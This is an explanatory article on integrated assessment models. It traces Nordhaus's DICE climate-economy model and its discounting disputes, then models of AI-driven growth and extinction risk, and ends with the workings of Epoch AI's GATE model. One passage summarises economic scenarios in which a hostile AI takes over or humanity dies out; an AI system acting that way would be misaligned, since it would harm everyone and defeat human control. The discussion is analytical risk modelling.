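# Integrated assessment models of AI: from Nordhaus's climate model to GATE

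## Nordhaus's DICE model and the dispute over its assumptions

An integrated assessment model (IAM) represents how a physical or technical process and the economy affect each other. This kind of model suits AI because spending on computers makes AI more capable, and more capable AI can raise the economic output that pays for more computers.

The best-known IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model. William Nordhaus (1941–2026), an economist at Yale, published the first version in 1992 and revised it for three decades. He received the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. The US and other governments have used DICE to put a price on carbon emissions. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, used the same form for GATE, its model of AI automation.

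Nordhaus began as a critic of large models. In 1973 he reviewed *World Dynamics*, a book in which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester simulated population, resources and pollution and predicted collapse. In *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)*, Decker (2026) writes that the review faulted Forrester for linking many variables without testing any of them against data. Forrester's equations implied that doubling both the mines and the forges would quadruple iron output, and nobody in his simulated world switched to another material when one grew scarce. Nordhaus's view, reproduced in slides from Georgia Tech (2018), was that the collapse would not come if people could replace scarce natural resources with things they can produce, and if prices worked properly. DICE has much of what he found missing in Forrester's model, including people who look ahead and numbers drawn from published studies. Critics of Nordhaus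 later made the quality of those numbers one of their main objections.

### Once round the loop

DICE is a small model. In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2017) reported that it had 12 behavioural equations and about 240 lines of code, and that a 1,000-year run took five seconds.

The loop starts with output. The world produces a single good, Y, from capital K and labor L:

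Y(t) = A(t) · K(t)^γ · L(t)^(1−γ)

Here A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, and γ sets how much capital matters relative to labor. Carbon dioxide emissions equal output times its carbon intensity, minus the share society chooses to cut, plus a smaller amount from land use.

Some of that carbon stays in the air, and the oceans and land absorb the rest. In DICE-2023, the latest version, which Nordhaus built with the economist Lint Barrage, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share as total emissions grow. Warming rises with the logarithm of the carbon in the air, so each doubling eventually adds about 3°C, though the oceans delay the rise.

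A damage function, the formula that turns a harm such as warming into lost output, closes the loop:

Ω(t) = ψ₁ · T(t) + ψ₂ · T(t)²

T is the rise in average global temperature since preindustrial times. Recent versions set ψ₁ to zero, so damage grows with the square of warming and twice the warming costs four times as much. Cutting emissions also costs a share of output, Λ. What remains is

Q(t) = [1 − Λ(t)] · [1 − Ω(t)] · Y(t)

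People consume part of Q and invest the rest, which becomes capital for the next round of production.

Nordhaus's *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* put the damage in the 2016 version, DICE-2016R, at 2.1% of world income at 3°C of warming and 8.5% at 6°C. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) raised the 3°C figure to 3.1%. Its formula would give about 12.4% at 6°C, but Barrage and Nordhaus fitted it to warming of up to 4°C and call it poorly suited to higher temperatures.

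Someone has to decide how much to save and how far to cut emissions. In DICE that is a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses all saving and investment to maximize people's welfare over time. In the 2016 version the planner maximizes

W = Σ L(t) · [c(t)^(1−η) / (1−η)] · (1+β)^(−t)

where c is consumption per person and L, which stood for labor above, is population. Time preference, β, is the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less merely because it is later. Utility curvature, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner also has perfect foresight, a simplification that *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* spells out: the planner knows in advance what warming will cost and how the price of cutting emissions will change.

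In DICE, cutting emissions is an investment like any other, since the planner gives up consumption now to have more later. In DICE-2023, eliminating emissions would have cost 11% of output in 2020 and would cost 2.7% in 2100. The model projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under the policies in force in 2023, and 2.6°C on the planner's best path.

The calculation also gives the social cost of carbon, which is today's value of all the consumption lost because of one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate it at $66 for a ton emitted in 2020 under those same policies, and at $50 on the planner's path.

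### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Much of the harm from a ton emitted today will fall on people who live decades or centuries from now, so the price of that ton depends heavily on how much the planner discounts the future.

Compare one extra unit of consumption next year with one extra unit today. Next year's unit counts for less by β, simply because it comes later. It also counts for less because people will be richer by then. If consumption per person grows by g percent a year, and each percent of growth lowers the value of a further unit by η percent, the value drops by η times g percent. Adding the two gives the consumption discount rate, r, the rate at which the planner discounts future goods:

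r = β + ηg

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reports that in DICE-2016 next year's welfare counts for 0.985 of this year's, which makes β 1.5%, and that η is 1.45. With growth of 2% a year, r is then 4.4%. Nordhaus forecast growth of 1.9% a year to 2100, which gives an r of just under 4.3%, consistent with the average of 4¼% that he reported.

The economist Nicholas Stern used very different values in the review of climate economics that he led for the British government in 2006.

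| | DICE-2016, growth rounded | Stern Review |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference, β | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Utility curvature, η | 1.45 | 1 |
| Growth per person, g | 2% | 1.3% |
| Consumption discount rate, r | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years | about $12 billion | about $247 billion |

With continuous compounding, the same loss weighs twenty times as much on Stern's values as on Nordhaus's.

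The difference in β explains less than half of the gap between Nordhaus's r and Stern's, although people often describe the dispute as one about β, or whether the welfare of the unborn should count in full. Replacing Nordhaus's β with Stern's lowers r from 4.4% to 3.0%. Using Stern's η as well lowers it to 2.1%, and his assumption of slower growth accounts for the rest of the gap.

Stern argues for a β near zero on moral grounds, because he holds that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person is born. He sets it at 0.1% rather than zero to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. Nordhaus called this the prescriptive approach and preferred a descriptive one, in which β and η must match observed saving and returns on capital. He argued from opportunity cost, since money spent on cutting emissions could go into other investments. *Climate change*, his Nobel lecture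 (Nordhaus, 2018), puts the return on those investments at about 5% a year once risk is included. If emission cuts return only 1.4%, people in the next century would be better off inheriting the other investments.

Nordhaus's side can also object that a planner who cares enough about the future to use a low discount rate should save far more of everything. In Barrage and Nordhaus's runs with low discount rates, the planner does save far more, and the extra capital raises output so much that emissions are higher in the early years.

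But the opportunity-cost argument works only if somebody actually sets the money aside and keeps it for a century for the people whom warming will hurt. Market returns also reflect how living people weigh their own present against their own future, a choice in which the unborn take no part. Moral philosophers have therefore focused more on the discount rate than on anything else in Nordhaus's work, according to Kelleher's *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize* (2019). Kelleher places Nordhaus's rates among the highest in climate economics. Data alone cannot settle the dispute, because Nordhaus needed a moral premise to get from how people save to how a planner should save. He conceded in the lecture that the debate was as unsettled as it had been three decades earlier.

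The results depend heavily on the discount rate. In DICE-2016R, using Stern's discounting raises the social cost of carbon for 2015 from $31 a ton to $197. In DICE-2023, the social cost for 2020 is $32 a ton at a constant rate of 5%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses a different model with newer damage estimates and reports $185 at a near-term rate of 2%, close to the DICE figure for that rate. Much of the disagreement between published estimates therefore comes from the choice of discount rate.

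Expert opinion leans towards Stern. Cai cites a survey by Moritz Drupp and colleagues in which the median expert chose a discount rate of 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus nevertheless stayed close to the old figure, using a different method. They started from a riskless return of 2% and added half of a 5% risk premium, reasoning that investments in climate protection share some of the economy's ordinary risks. The resulting rate is 4.5% in the near term and declines later. They admit that the evidence for adding half the premium is thin.

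### How much evidence stands behind the damage function

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that IAMs have such serious flaws that they are almost useless for judging policy. The damage function is the part most open to criticism. Nordhaus derived its coefficient from a survey of published studies, and by his own account those studies mostly stop at 3°C of warming. The 8.5% loss at 6°C is therefore mainly an extrapolation, roughly four times the 3°C figure because the damage function is quadratic.

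Keen, Lenton and colleagues also attack the 3°C figure in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021). Nordhaus first estimated the loss in 1991, at a quarter of a percent of US income. He raised it to about 1% for the world to cover what he had been unable to measure, and called the adjustment ad hoc. Many later studies copied his method of adding up losses industry by industry, and Keen and colleagues object that this treats any industry sheltered from the weather as safe from climate change. They compare the results with physical research, including a study which found that heat and humidity in Jakarta would become permanently lethal at 3.8°C of warming, and that New York would have 55 deadly days a year at 5.5°C. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the figure Nordhaus was using by 2018, a loss of 7.9% of output at 6°C.

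Keen and colleagues wrote before DICE-2023, in which Barrage and Nordhaus nearly doubled the damage coefficient. The new estimate is a 3.1% loss at 3°C. Of that, 1.6 points come from an updated survey of the literature and 1 point from a study of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Barrage and Nordhaus added the last half point on their own judgment, to cover what the studies leave out. When they ran the model with an alternative estimate of 9% at 3°C, the social cost of carbon for 2020 rose from $50 to $124. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* used another damage estimate in an older version of DICE and found that the best path keeps warming to around 2°C, the target governments agreed in Paris in 2015.

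Anyone who disagrees with the damage function can replace it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Nordhaus counted this among the main advantages of an IAM. He also thought a rough estimate of damage was better than none, since leaving a harm out treats it as zero. Both points are sound, but they defend the framework, whereas Pindyck objected to the numbers that governments took from it.

Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024) answer him more directly in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, arguing that a decade of richer data, better climate science and new computing methods, including machine learning, has made IAMs a useful guide to policy. That seems fair for moderate warming, but no computing method can supply observations of an economy at 5°C of warming.

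### Averages and catastrophe

DICE uses a smooth curve fitted to average temperature, which leaves out sharp thresholds. Nordhaus defended this by citing a 2008 survey of tipping points by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and others. He read it as finding that no critical tipping point would play out within 300 years unless warming reached 3°C. Keen and colleagues, who include Lenton, dispute that reading in their paper, and they are plainly right. According to the survey, Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet could tip at between 0.5°C and 2°C of warming. The 300 years were how long Greenland's ice would take to finish melting, and the melting could become irreversible much earlier.

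Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, expressed the worry about catastrophe mathematically. He considered the case where the probability of very large losses shrinks only slowly as the losses grow, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. In the planner's formula, when η is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of ruin shrinks more slowly than the harm grows, the expected loss has no upper bound. The policy then depends on the unlikely extremes and hardly at all on the central estimate. Weitzman also proposed a steeper damage function, in which half of all output is lost at 6°C. In 2026 researchers at the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker renewed the broader objection that catastrophic risks are obscured when damages are represented by smooth averages.

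Nordhaus rejected the claim that he had ignored catastrophe, because his damage estimates included a kind of insurance premium for unlikely disasters. Keen and colleagues themselves describe one example, his estimate that a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation might cost a quarter of world output or more. This one risk made up about half of his total damages at 3°C. But he gave the collapse a probability of only 0.6% at that temperature, and the size of the premium depends on that probability. He also said there was no serious evidence of fat tails in the distribution of damages. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because studies that mostly stop at 3°C could hardly have found any.

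Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek later gave a better answer by turning DICE into a stochastic model, DSICE, in which events can occur at random. Above a threshold temperature, further warming raises the yearly chance that the climate tips. The planner knows this chance but not when the climate will tip or how much damage will eventually follow. Cai, Judd and Lontzek also changed the welfare formula so that dislike of risk is set separately from η.

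In DSICE, the social cost of carbon before any tipping point is well above the DICE figure, because each ton avoided helps to prevent or delay tipping. Once the climate has tipped, it drops immediately, even though most of the damage is still to come, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the tipping. When Cai, Lenton and Lontzek included five tipping points that can trigger one another, the initial social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold. Nordhaus's framework can therefore account for catastrophe, and doing so changes the results a great deal, but the probabilities and damages assumed for tipping points come mostly from expert judgment.

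### Technical progress from outside

In the standard DICE, TFP rises along a path fixed in advance, which neither the planner's decisions nor warming can change. Clean technology also improves on a fixed schedule, so deploying more of it early does not make it cheaper later. In DICE-2023, the carbon intensity of output initially falls by 1.5% a year. The price of the technology that could replace all fossil fuels falls by 1% a year until 2050, when it reaches $515 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, and by 0.1% a year after that.

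The dispute over damage also depends on how DICE treats growth. In the model, warming lowers each year's output, and therefore investment, but does not affect the main source of growth. At the 1.9% growth that Nordhaus forecast, income per person in 2100 is almost five times its 2015 level. After subtracting 8.5%, the full loss at 6°C, it is still about four and a half times that level. Keen and colleagues conclude that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse at any level of damage. Forrester's model, by contrast, could hardly avoid one.

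Nordhaus partly addressed this in a variant called R&DICE, which includes induced innovation, meaning research that responds to incentives. It draws on the work of Paul Romer, whose explanation of how economies produce new ideas earned him a share of the 2018 prize with Nordhaus. But in their 2023 model, Nordhaus and Barrage still kept progress in both TFP and clean technology outside the planner's control. For TFP, this simplification is tolerable in a model of climate policy, because a carbon tax probably has little effect on the overall pace of invention. It is not tolerable in a model of AI, because a faster pace of invention is one of the main effects economists expect AI to have.

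## Early models of AI-driven growth and of its catastrophic risk

DICE leaves out any effect of AI on growth, but Nordhaus examined that question separately in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He tested the idea that progress in computing will push the economy past a threshold after which growth keeps accelerating. For measurement, he set the threshold at growth of 20% a year. Later work on AI often uses the term "explosive growth", which means growth above 30% a year.

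### Substitution and bottlenecks

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, according to Nordhaus's 2017 draft of the paper. That alone need not make the economy grow faster, because production also takes labor, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily computing can replace them. A common way to write this is

Y = [a · M^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where M is the work that machines do, L is the work that people do, and a sets the weight of machine work. The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. At ρ = 1 the two are interchangeable. DICE's production function corresponds to ρ = 0.

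When ρ is below zero, whichever kind of work is scarce limits output. Suppose human and machine work start at the same level with equal weight, and ρ is −0.5. If machine work then becomes unlimited, output rises to four times its original level and stops there, because it still depends on human work, which has not increased. This bottleneck is also known as the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who argued in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth can come to dominate spending and reduce overall growth.

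When ρ is above zero, machines take over a rising share of production until output is nearly proportional to the stock of machines times their productivity. Part of that output goes into building more and better machines, so the growth rate keeps rising. In Nordhaus's example, labor is constant, machines improve by 10% a year and ρ is 0.2, which he states as an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth goes off his chart after about 70 years. Because machines never replace people completely, wages soar too, although labor's share of income shrinks towards zero.

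Nordhaus looked for signs of this in US data. On the consumer side, he found that the goods whose prices fell fastest had lost a little of their share of total spending since 1929. This shift, known as the Baumol effect, slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year. On the production side, he proposed six tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (ρ above 0) | ρ close to 0, too close to tell which side | Unclear |
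| Productivity growth accelerates | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows faster than output, at an accelerating rate | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly from 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Slow rise, strongest in intellectual property | Passed |
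| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Failed |

Even the two tests that passed gave only weak support. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth reaches 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income, which would happen around 2100 if capital's share kept rising at its recent pace. Information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the published version of his article for the finding that 20% growth is a century or more away.

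The tests can show whether an acceleration has begun, but they are a poor guide to when one will begin. The draft's data end between 2012 and 2015, so a trend fitted to them cannot reflect technologies that arrived later. Readers in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, also objected that the method relies on a fairly small amount of short-run data. Nordhaus hoped the tests would serve as a running scoreboard, which is a sensible use.

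He also explained why past automation may be a misleading guide. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none raises that figure without limit. In the formula, the bottleneck disappears only when machines can do everything.

### From compute to automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long that last stretch would take. He wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and he started from what it takes to train AI. He counted computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and adjusted it for better algorithms. The result is effective compute:

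effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, each FLOP counts twice. Davidson guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP, and training AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32. The FLOP gap is the difference between the two, four orders of magnitude. His evidence, which he acknowledged was thin, included the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times as large, and the way ability varies with brain size in humans and animals. He considered a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

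At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and how many tasks AI can take over as a result. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. AI also takes over tasks in hardware and software research, which improves chips and algorithms and so increases the effective compute in the next training run. On Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while a doubling of spending on software research yields only 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

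Bottlenecks slow this loop. Davidson set ρ at −0.5, based on evidence he called weakly relevant. When AI automates half of all tasks, people can move to the other half, which doubles output. Unlimited AI work on the automated half can multiply that by four at most, as in the example above, so output can reach at most eight times its original level. When AI automates 75% of tasks, the limit is 64 times the original level. Even after AI can do all cognitive work, a shortage of machinery still limits output. Davidson estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that unlimited AI with no new equipment would raise output only about sixfold.

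With his best guesses for every input, AI went from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about five years. Without AI's own contribution, this took about twelve. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and got a median of three years, with 80% of the results between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for AI able to do all cognitive work was 2043. For a given difficulty of full automation, a wider FLOP gap lengthens the transition but also makes it end earlier, because useful AI arrives sooner and speeds up the remaining research.

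The speed of the economic effects is the least reliable part of these 2023 forecasts. In the median run, world output is doubling every 0.7 years a year before full automation. Davidson thought this too fast, because his model leaves out delays in putting AI to use. He also set the path of investment by hand. Spending jumps once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, when he assumed the world would recognize AI's potential. Unlike DICE, where a planner weighs emission cuts against consumption, the model has no one who weighs spending on chips against consumption.

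*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes households that make such a choice, and tracks wages. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can perform every task up to a threshold that rises exponentially. In their simulations ρ is −1, so people earn well as long as their labor is scarce in the tasks left to them. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while new capital raises wages by making labor scarcer, so the path of wages depends on which happens faster. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise at roughly the same rate. If machines can do everything after 20 years, growth settles at 18% a year, but wages collapse before the last task is automated. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse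 after about three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated.

Wages soar in Nordhaus's simulation but collapse in two of these models, because Nordhaus assumes that people can always add something to what machines produce. Korinek and Suh give the better account of what full automation would mean, but compute in their main model grows at a fixed rate regardless of how much the economy invests in it, so economic growth does not feed back into compute.

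### Growth against the risk of extinction

Nothing in these models makes AI dangerous. DICE's damage function could add a harm, but it takes away a share of output, whereas extinction leaves nobody to consume the rest. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, therefore let the harm act on survival directly. Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave the planner one decision, which is how many years, T, to run AI. In his main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. With today's consumption set to 1, the planner maximizes

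W = e^(−0.01T) · u(e^(0.1T))

which is the probability of surviving multiplied by the utility of the consumption reached.

Using DICE's utility formula to evaluate extinction risk requires a change. When η, the utility curvature, is above 1, the formula gives negative utility at every level of consumption, so a planner who counted extinction as zero would prefer it to any life. This problem doesn't arise in DICE because its population follows a fixed path. Jones adds a constant, chosen so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, which gives life at today's standard a utility of 6 units. An online extension of *The AI Dilemma* examines the resulting upper limits on utility.

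With η = 1, utility is 6 plus the logarithm of consumption. Another year of AI adds 0.1 units of utility and carries a 1% risk of losing all of it. At the start, that risk is an expected loss of 0.06 units, so the planner goes ahead. After 40 years, consumption has risen about 55-fold and total utility has reached 10. The expected yearly loss is then 0.1 units, which equals the gain, so the planner stops. By then, the chance that AI has killed everyone is one in three. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss in the first year would be 0.12 units, more than the gain of 0.1, and the planner would never start. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024) reports both results and Jones's surprise at the first.

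A higher η changes the answer, because it puts a ceiling on what riches are worth. Take the 1.45 that Nordhaus used in DICE-2016. Raising consumption from 1 to c adds

(1 − c^(−0.45)) / 0.45

units of utility. A tenfold rise adds about 1.43 units. As c grows, the term c^(−0.45) shrinks towards zero, so no rise, however large, adds more than 1/0.45, or 2.22. Putting three values of η into Jones's formula gives the following choices.

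| η | Gain from tenfold consumption | Largest possible gain | Years the planner runs AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | No limit | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.45 | 1.43 | 2.22 | 9 | 2.4-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

Even a true singularity, with infinite consumption, would raise total utility only from 6 to 8.22 at η = 1.45, so the planner would reject it if the chance of extinction were above 27%. At η = 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

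Stern's choice of η = 1 therefore makes the planner protect later generations in climate policy, but in Jones's model of AI it makes the planner accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

According to Gilson, a cautious planner who would otherwise accept a 4% risk would accept 25% or more if AI also halved mortality. Each extra year of life is worth 6 units or more, and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. For cautious people, the case for taking the risk therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits, and the estimate of how much AI could reduce mortality is an assumption.

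### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, the planner can only run AI or stop it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that AI will arrive anyway and asked how much safety is worth. His benchmark was Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

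How much to spend on safety also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's rule sets the ratio of safety spending to consumption equal to the product of the risk, the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending. If the risk is 1%, remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the rule sets safety spending at 1.8% of consumption.

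His full model gives a much higher figure. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

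Most of the increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from the assumed response to spending, which is 0.275 in the baseline instead of 0.01. Jones had no measurements on which to base this value, so it has less empirical support than DICE's damage coefficient, which at least summarizes published studies. Covid-19 doesn't provide that support either, because people reduced the risk by staying at home, and Jones notes that nobody has shown that the 4% was the right amount. His calculation supports the more limited conclusion that substantial spending is worthwhile if the risk is near 1% and money can remove a fair part of it.

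*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) brings back the option of not building the technology and compares several futures in which AI takes over most decisions. In the good one, the AI's goals match human welfare and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year. In the bad ones, humanity dies out at once, later through an accident whose risk has built up, or later still when a hostile AI gains some new capability. The model's planner would pay heavily to make the bad outcomes less likely. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner would often prefer not to develop such AI at all.

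As in Jones's model, the planner prefers to build AI only when utility has no upper limit, and even then would spend heavily on safety. Growiec and Prettner assume that a single AI takes over and that nobody can reverse it. Doubting this assumption weakens the case for refusing to build AI more than the case for safety spending, which requires only a small probability of disaster.

Extinction is also a narrow definition of catastrophe. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which humans keep control of AI, but that control belongs to very few people. Ownership becomes extremely concentrated, democratic institutions break down, and output may shrink as people stop investing in their own skills. A model with one planner and one average consumer cannot represent that harm.

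### The ethical objection

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, objects to the whole approach. CEI's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* criticizes MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model of how to regulate transformative technologies. Their model uses the Ramsey framework, the same kind of planner's calculation that gives the social cost of carbon in DICE. CEI argues that the framework has a shaky scientific basis and lends academic credibility to fears of an AI apocalypse.

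CEI is right about the shared framework, and the values of β and η are moral choices in both fields. But the case for AI safety depends little on the most disputed choice in climate economics, how much weight to give people not yet born. Most of the people AI might kill in the next decade are alive today, unlike many of those whom warming will harm. Jones gives future generations no weight in his baseline and still arrives at 15.8% of GDP. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the figure to 29.5%.

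Under the framework, a 33% risk of extinction is acceptable at η = 1, a gamble that most people would find appalling, so the framework does not lean towards alarm either. CEI's objection has more force against η itself, since raising it from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk to 4%. Jones pointed out to Gilson that an extra thousand dollars matters more to the poor, so poorer countries might accept risks that richer ones would refuse. He added that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

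## How GATE turns investment into compute, automation and growth

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines the feedback between compute and the economy in Davidson's model with the choice between investment and consumption in Korinek and Suh's. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) divide it into three modules. The first turns money into effective compute, the second turns that compute into automated tasks, and the third turns those tasks into output. A social planner like the one in DICE then splits the output among five uses: consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, AI chips, hardware research and software research. Spending on the last three increases effective compute.

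### From a dollar to compute

At the start of 2025, a dollar spent on chips buys about 10^18 FLOP a year, a figure based on the price and speed of Nvidia's H100. A dollar spent on hardware research makes later chips cheaper per FLOP, and a dollar spent on software research makes each FLOP count for more. In both kinds of research, efficiency grows at the rate

θ · X^(−φ) · R^λ · (room left)

where X is current efficiency, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that fits the formula to recent growth. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending helps, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The last factor starts at 1 and shrinks to 0 as efficiency approaches its assumed limit.

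| Default | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Efficiency growth at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Effect of spending, λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Rising difficulty, φ | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| Largest possible improvement | 100,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Chips that benefit | New ones only | All |

With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate of efficiency by only about a tenth. Little evidence supports this value. Erdil and colleagues started from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of research labor on Stockfish, a chess program, and lowered it because labor grows less than proportionally with spending. They used the result for chips as well.

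Software progress gets harder much sooner than hardware progress. GATE's default parameters imply that once algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the same research spending improves efficiency by 8% a year instead of 70%. Restoring the original pace would take about five million times the original spending, far more than world output.

Epoch AI counts the returns to research among the parameters that matter most in GATE, yet its published figures for them conflict. Dividing λ by φ gives the long-run return, or how many percent efficiency grows for each percent that research spending grows. The defaults above give 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. Epoch AI's documentation lists 5.2 and 1.25, which match the estimates before the correction from labor to money. For software, the two values fall on opposite sides of 1, the point that Epoch AI itself treats as the boundary between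 accelerating and slowing progress. (One table in the paper also prints λ for software as 0.0625. That is probably a slip, since the range beside it starts at 0.14.)

The stock of effective compute, C, then changes each year by

g · C − 0.30 · C + H · S · I

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency, H is FLOP per dollar, S is software efficiency and I is the value of new chips at their normal price. Better algorithms improve every chip already running, so their growth rate multiplies the whole stock. Hardware efficiency appears only in the last term, because a better design does nothing for chips that somebody has already installed. Software research therefore becomes more valuable as the stock grows, while hardware research pays off only through further purchases. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called this distinction critical and knew of no earlier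 economic model that made it.

The middle term is the loss of chips to wear, at 30% a year compared with 6.5% for ordinary capital. The 30% comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

Buying chips quickly also costs extra, because factories and their suppliers take time to expand. If the planner adds new chips equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in a year, each dollar's worth of chips costs

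[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8x

dollars. On the defaults, merely replacing the 30% that wears out costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price, so a dollar buys ten cents' worth. Expanding ordinary capital at that speed costs only 1.5 times the normal price. The 2 in the formula is a delay of two years, which matches records of how long chip factories take to build. The exponent of 4 is a judgment that chips are much harder to scale up than other capital, for which GATE uses an exponent of 2.

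### From compute to automated tasks

The planner splits effective compute between training AI and running it (inference). Anyone can copy a trained model without repeating the training, but every use of the model takes inference compute. GATE treats training as a single run that never stops, so each year's training compute adds to the total.

The size of that run determines which tasks AI can do. Erdil and colleagues line up all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest and assume that AI could already do 10% of them at the start. They inferred the 10% mainly from the share of world output that goes to computing. The rest depends on three defaults:

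- Full automation takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP.
- The largest training run at the start is 5×10^25, or 10^25.7, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra.
- The FLOP gap, Davidson's measure of the distance from partial to full automation, covers 0.55 of the distance between those two figures.

The distance is 10.8 powers of ten, so the gap is 5.94 and further automation begins at about 10^30.6. If z is the power of ten that training has reached, the share of tasks AI can do is

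- 10%, when z is below 30.56
- 10% + 90% × (z − 30.56) / 5.94, when z is between 30.56 and 36.5
- 100%, when z is above 36.5

Plotted against powers of ten of compute, the share of tasks automated is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin call this a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. But a sigmoid levels off gradually, so the last tasks take more and more compute, whereas in GATE every tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks until none remain. Benzell and Fradkin's main complaint, that little justifies the shape, is still fair. Erdil and colleagues chose it because it is simple, and any other rising curve could replace it.

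Extra inference can partly make up for a smaller training run, for example by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers. By default, the planner can use up to 10^5 times the minimum inference, and every two powers of ten of inference replace one of training. The maximum is therefore worth 2.5 powers of ten. A training run of 10^31 acts like one of 10^33.5, and the formula gives

10% + 90% × (33.5 − 30.56) / 5.94 ≈ 55%

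of tasks. Without the extra inference, the same run could automate only 17%. Both figures are calculations from the defaults.

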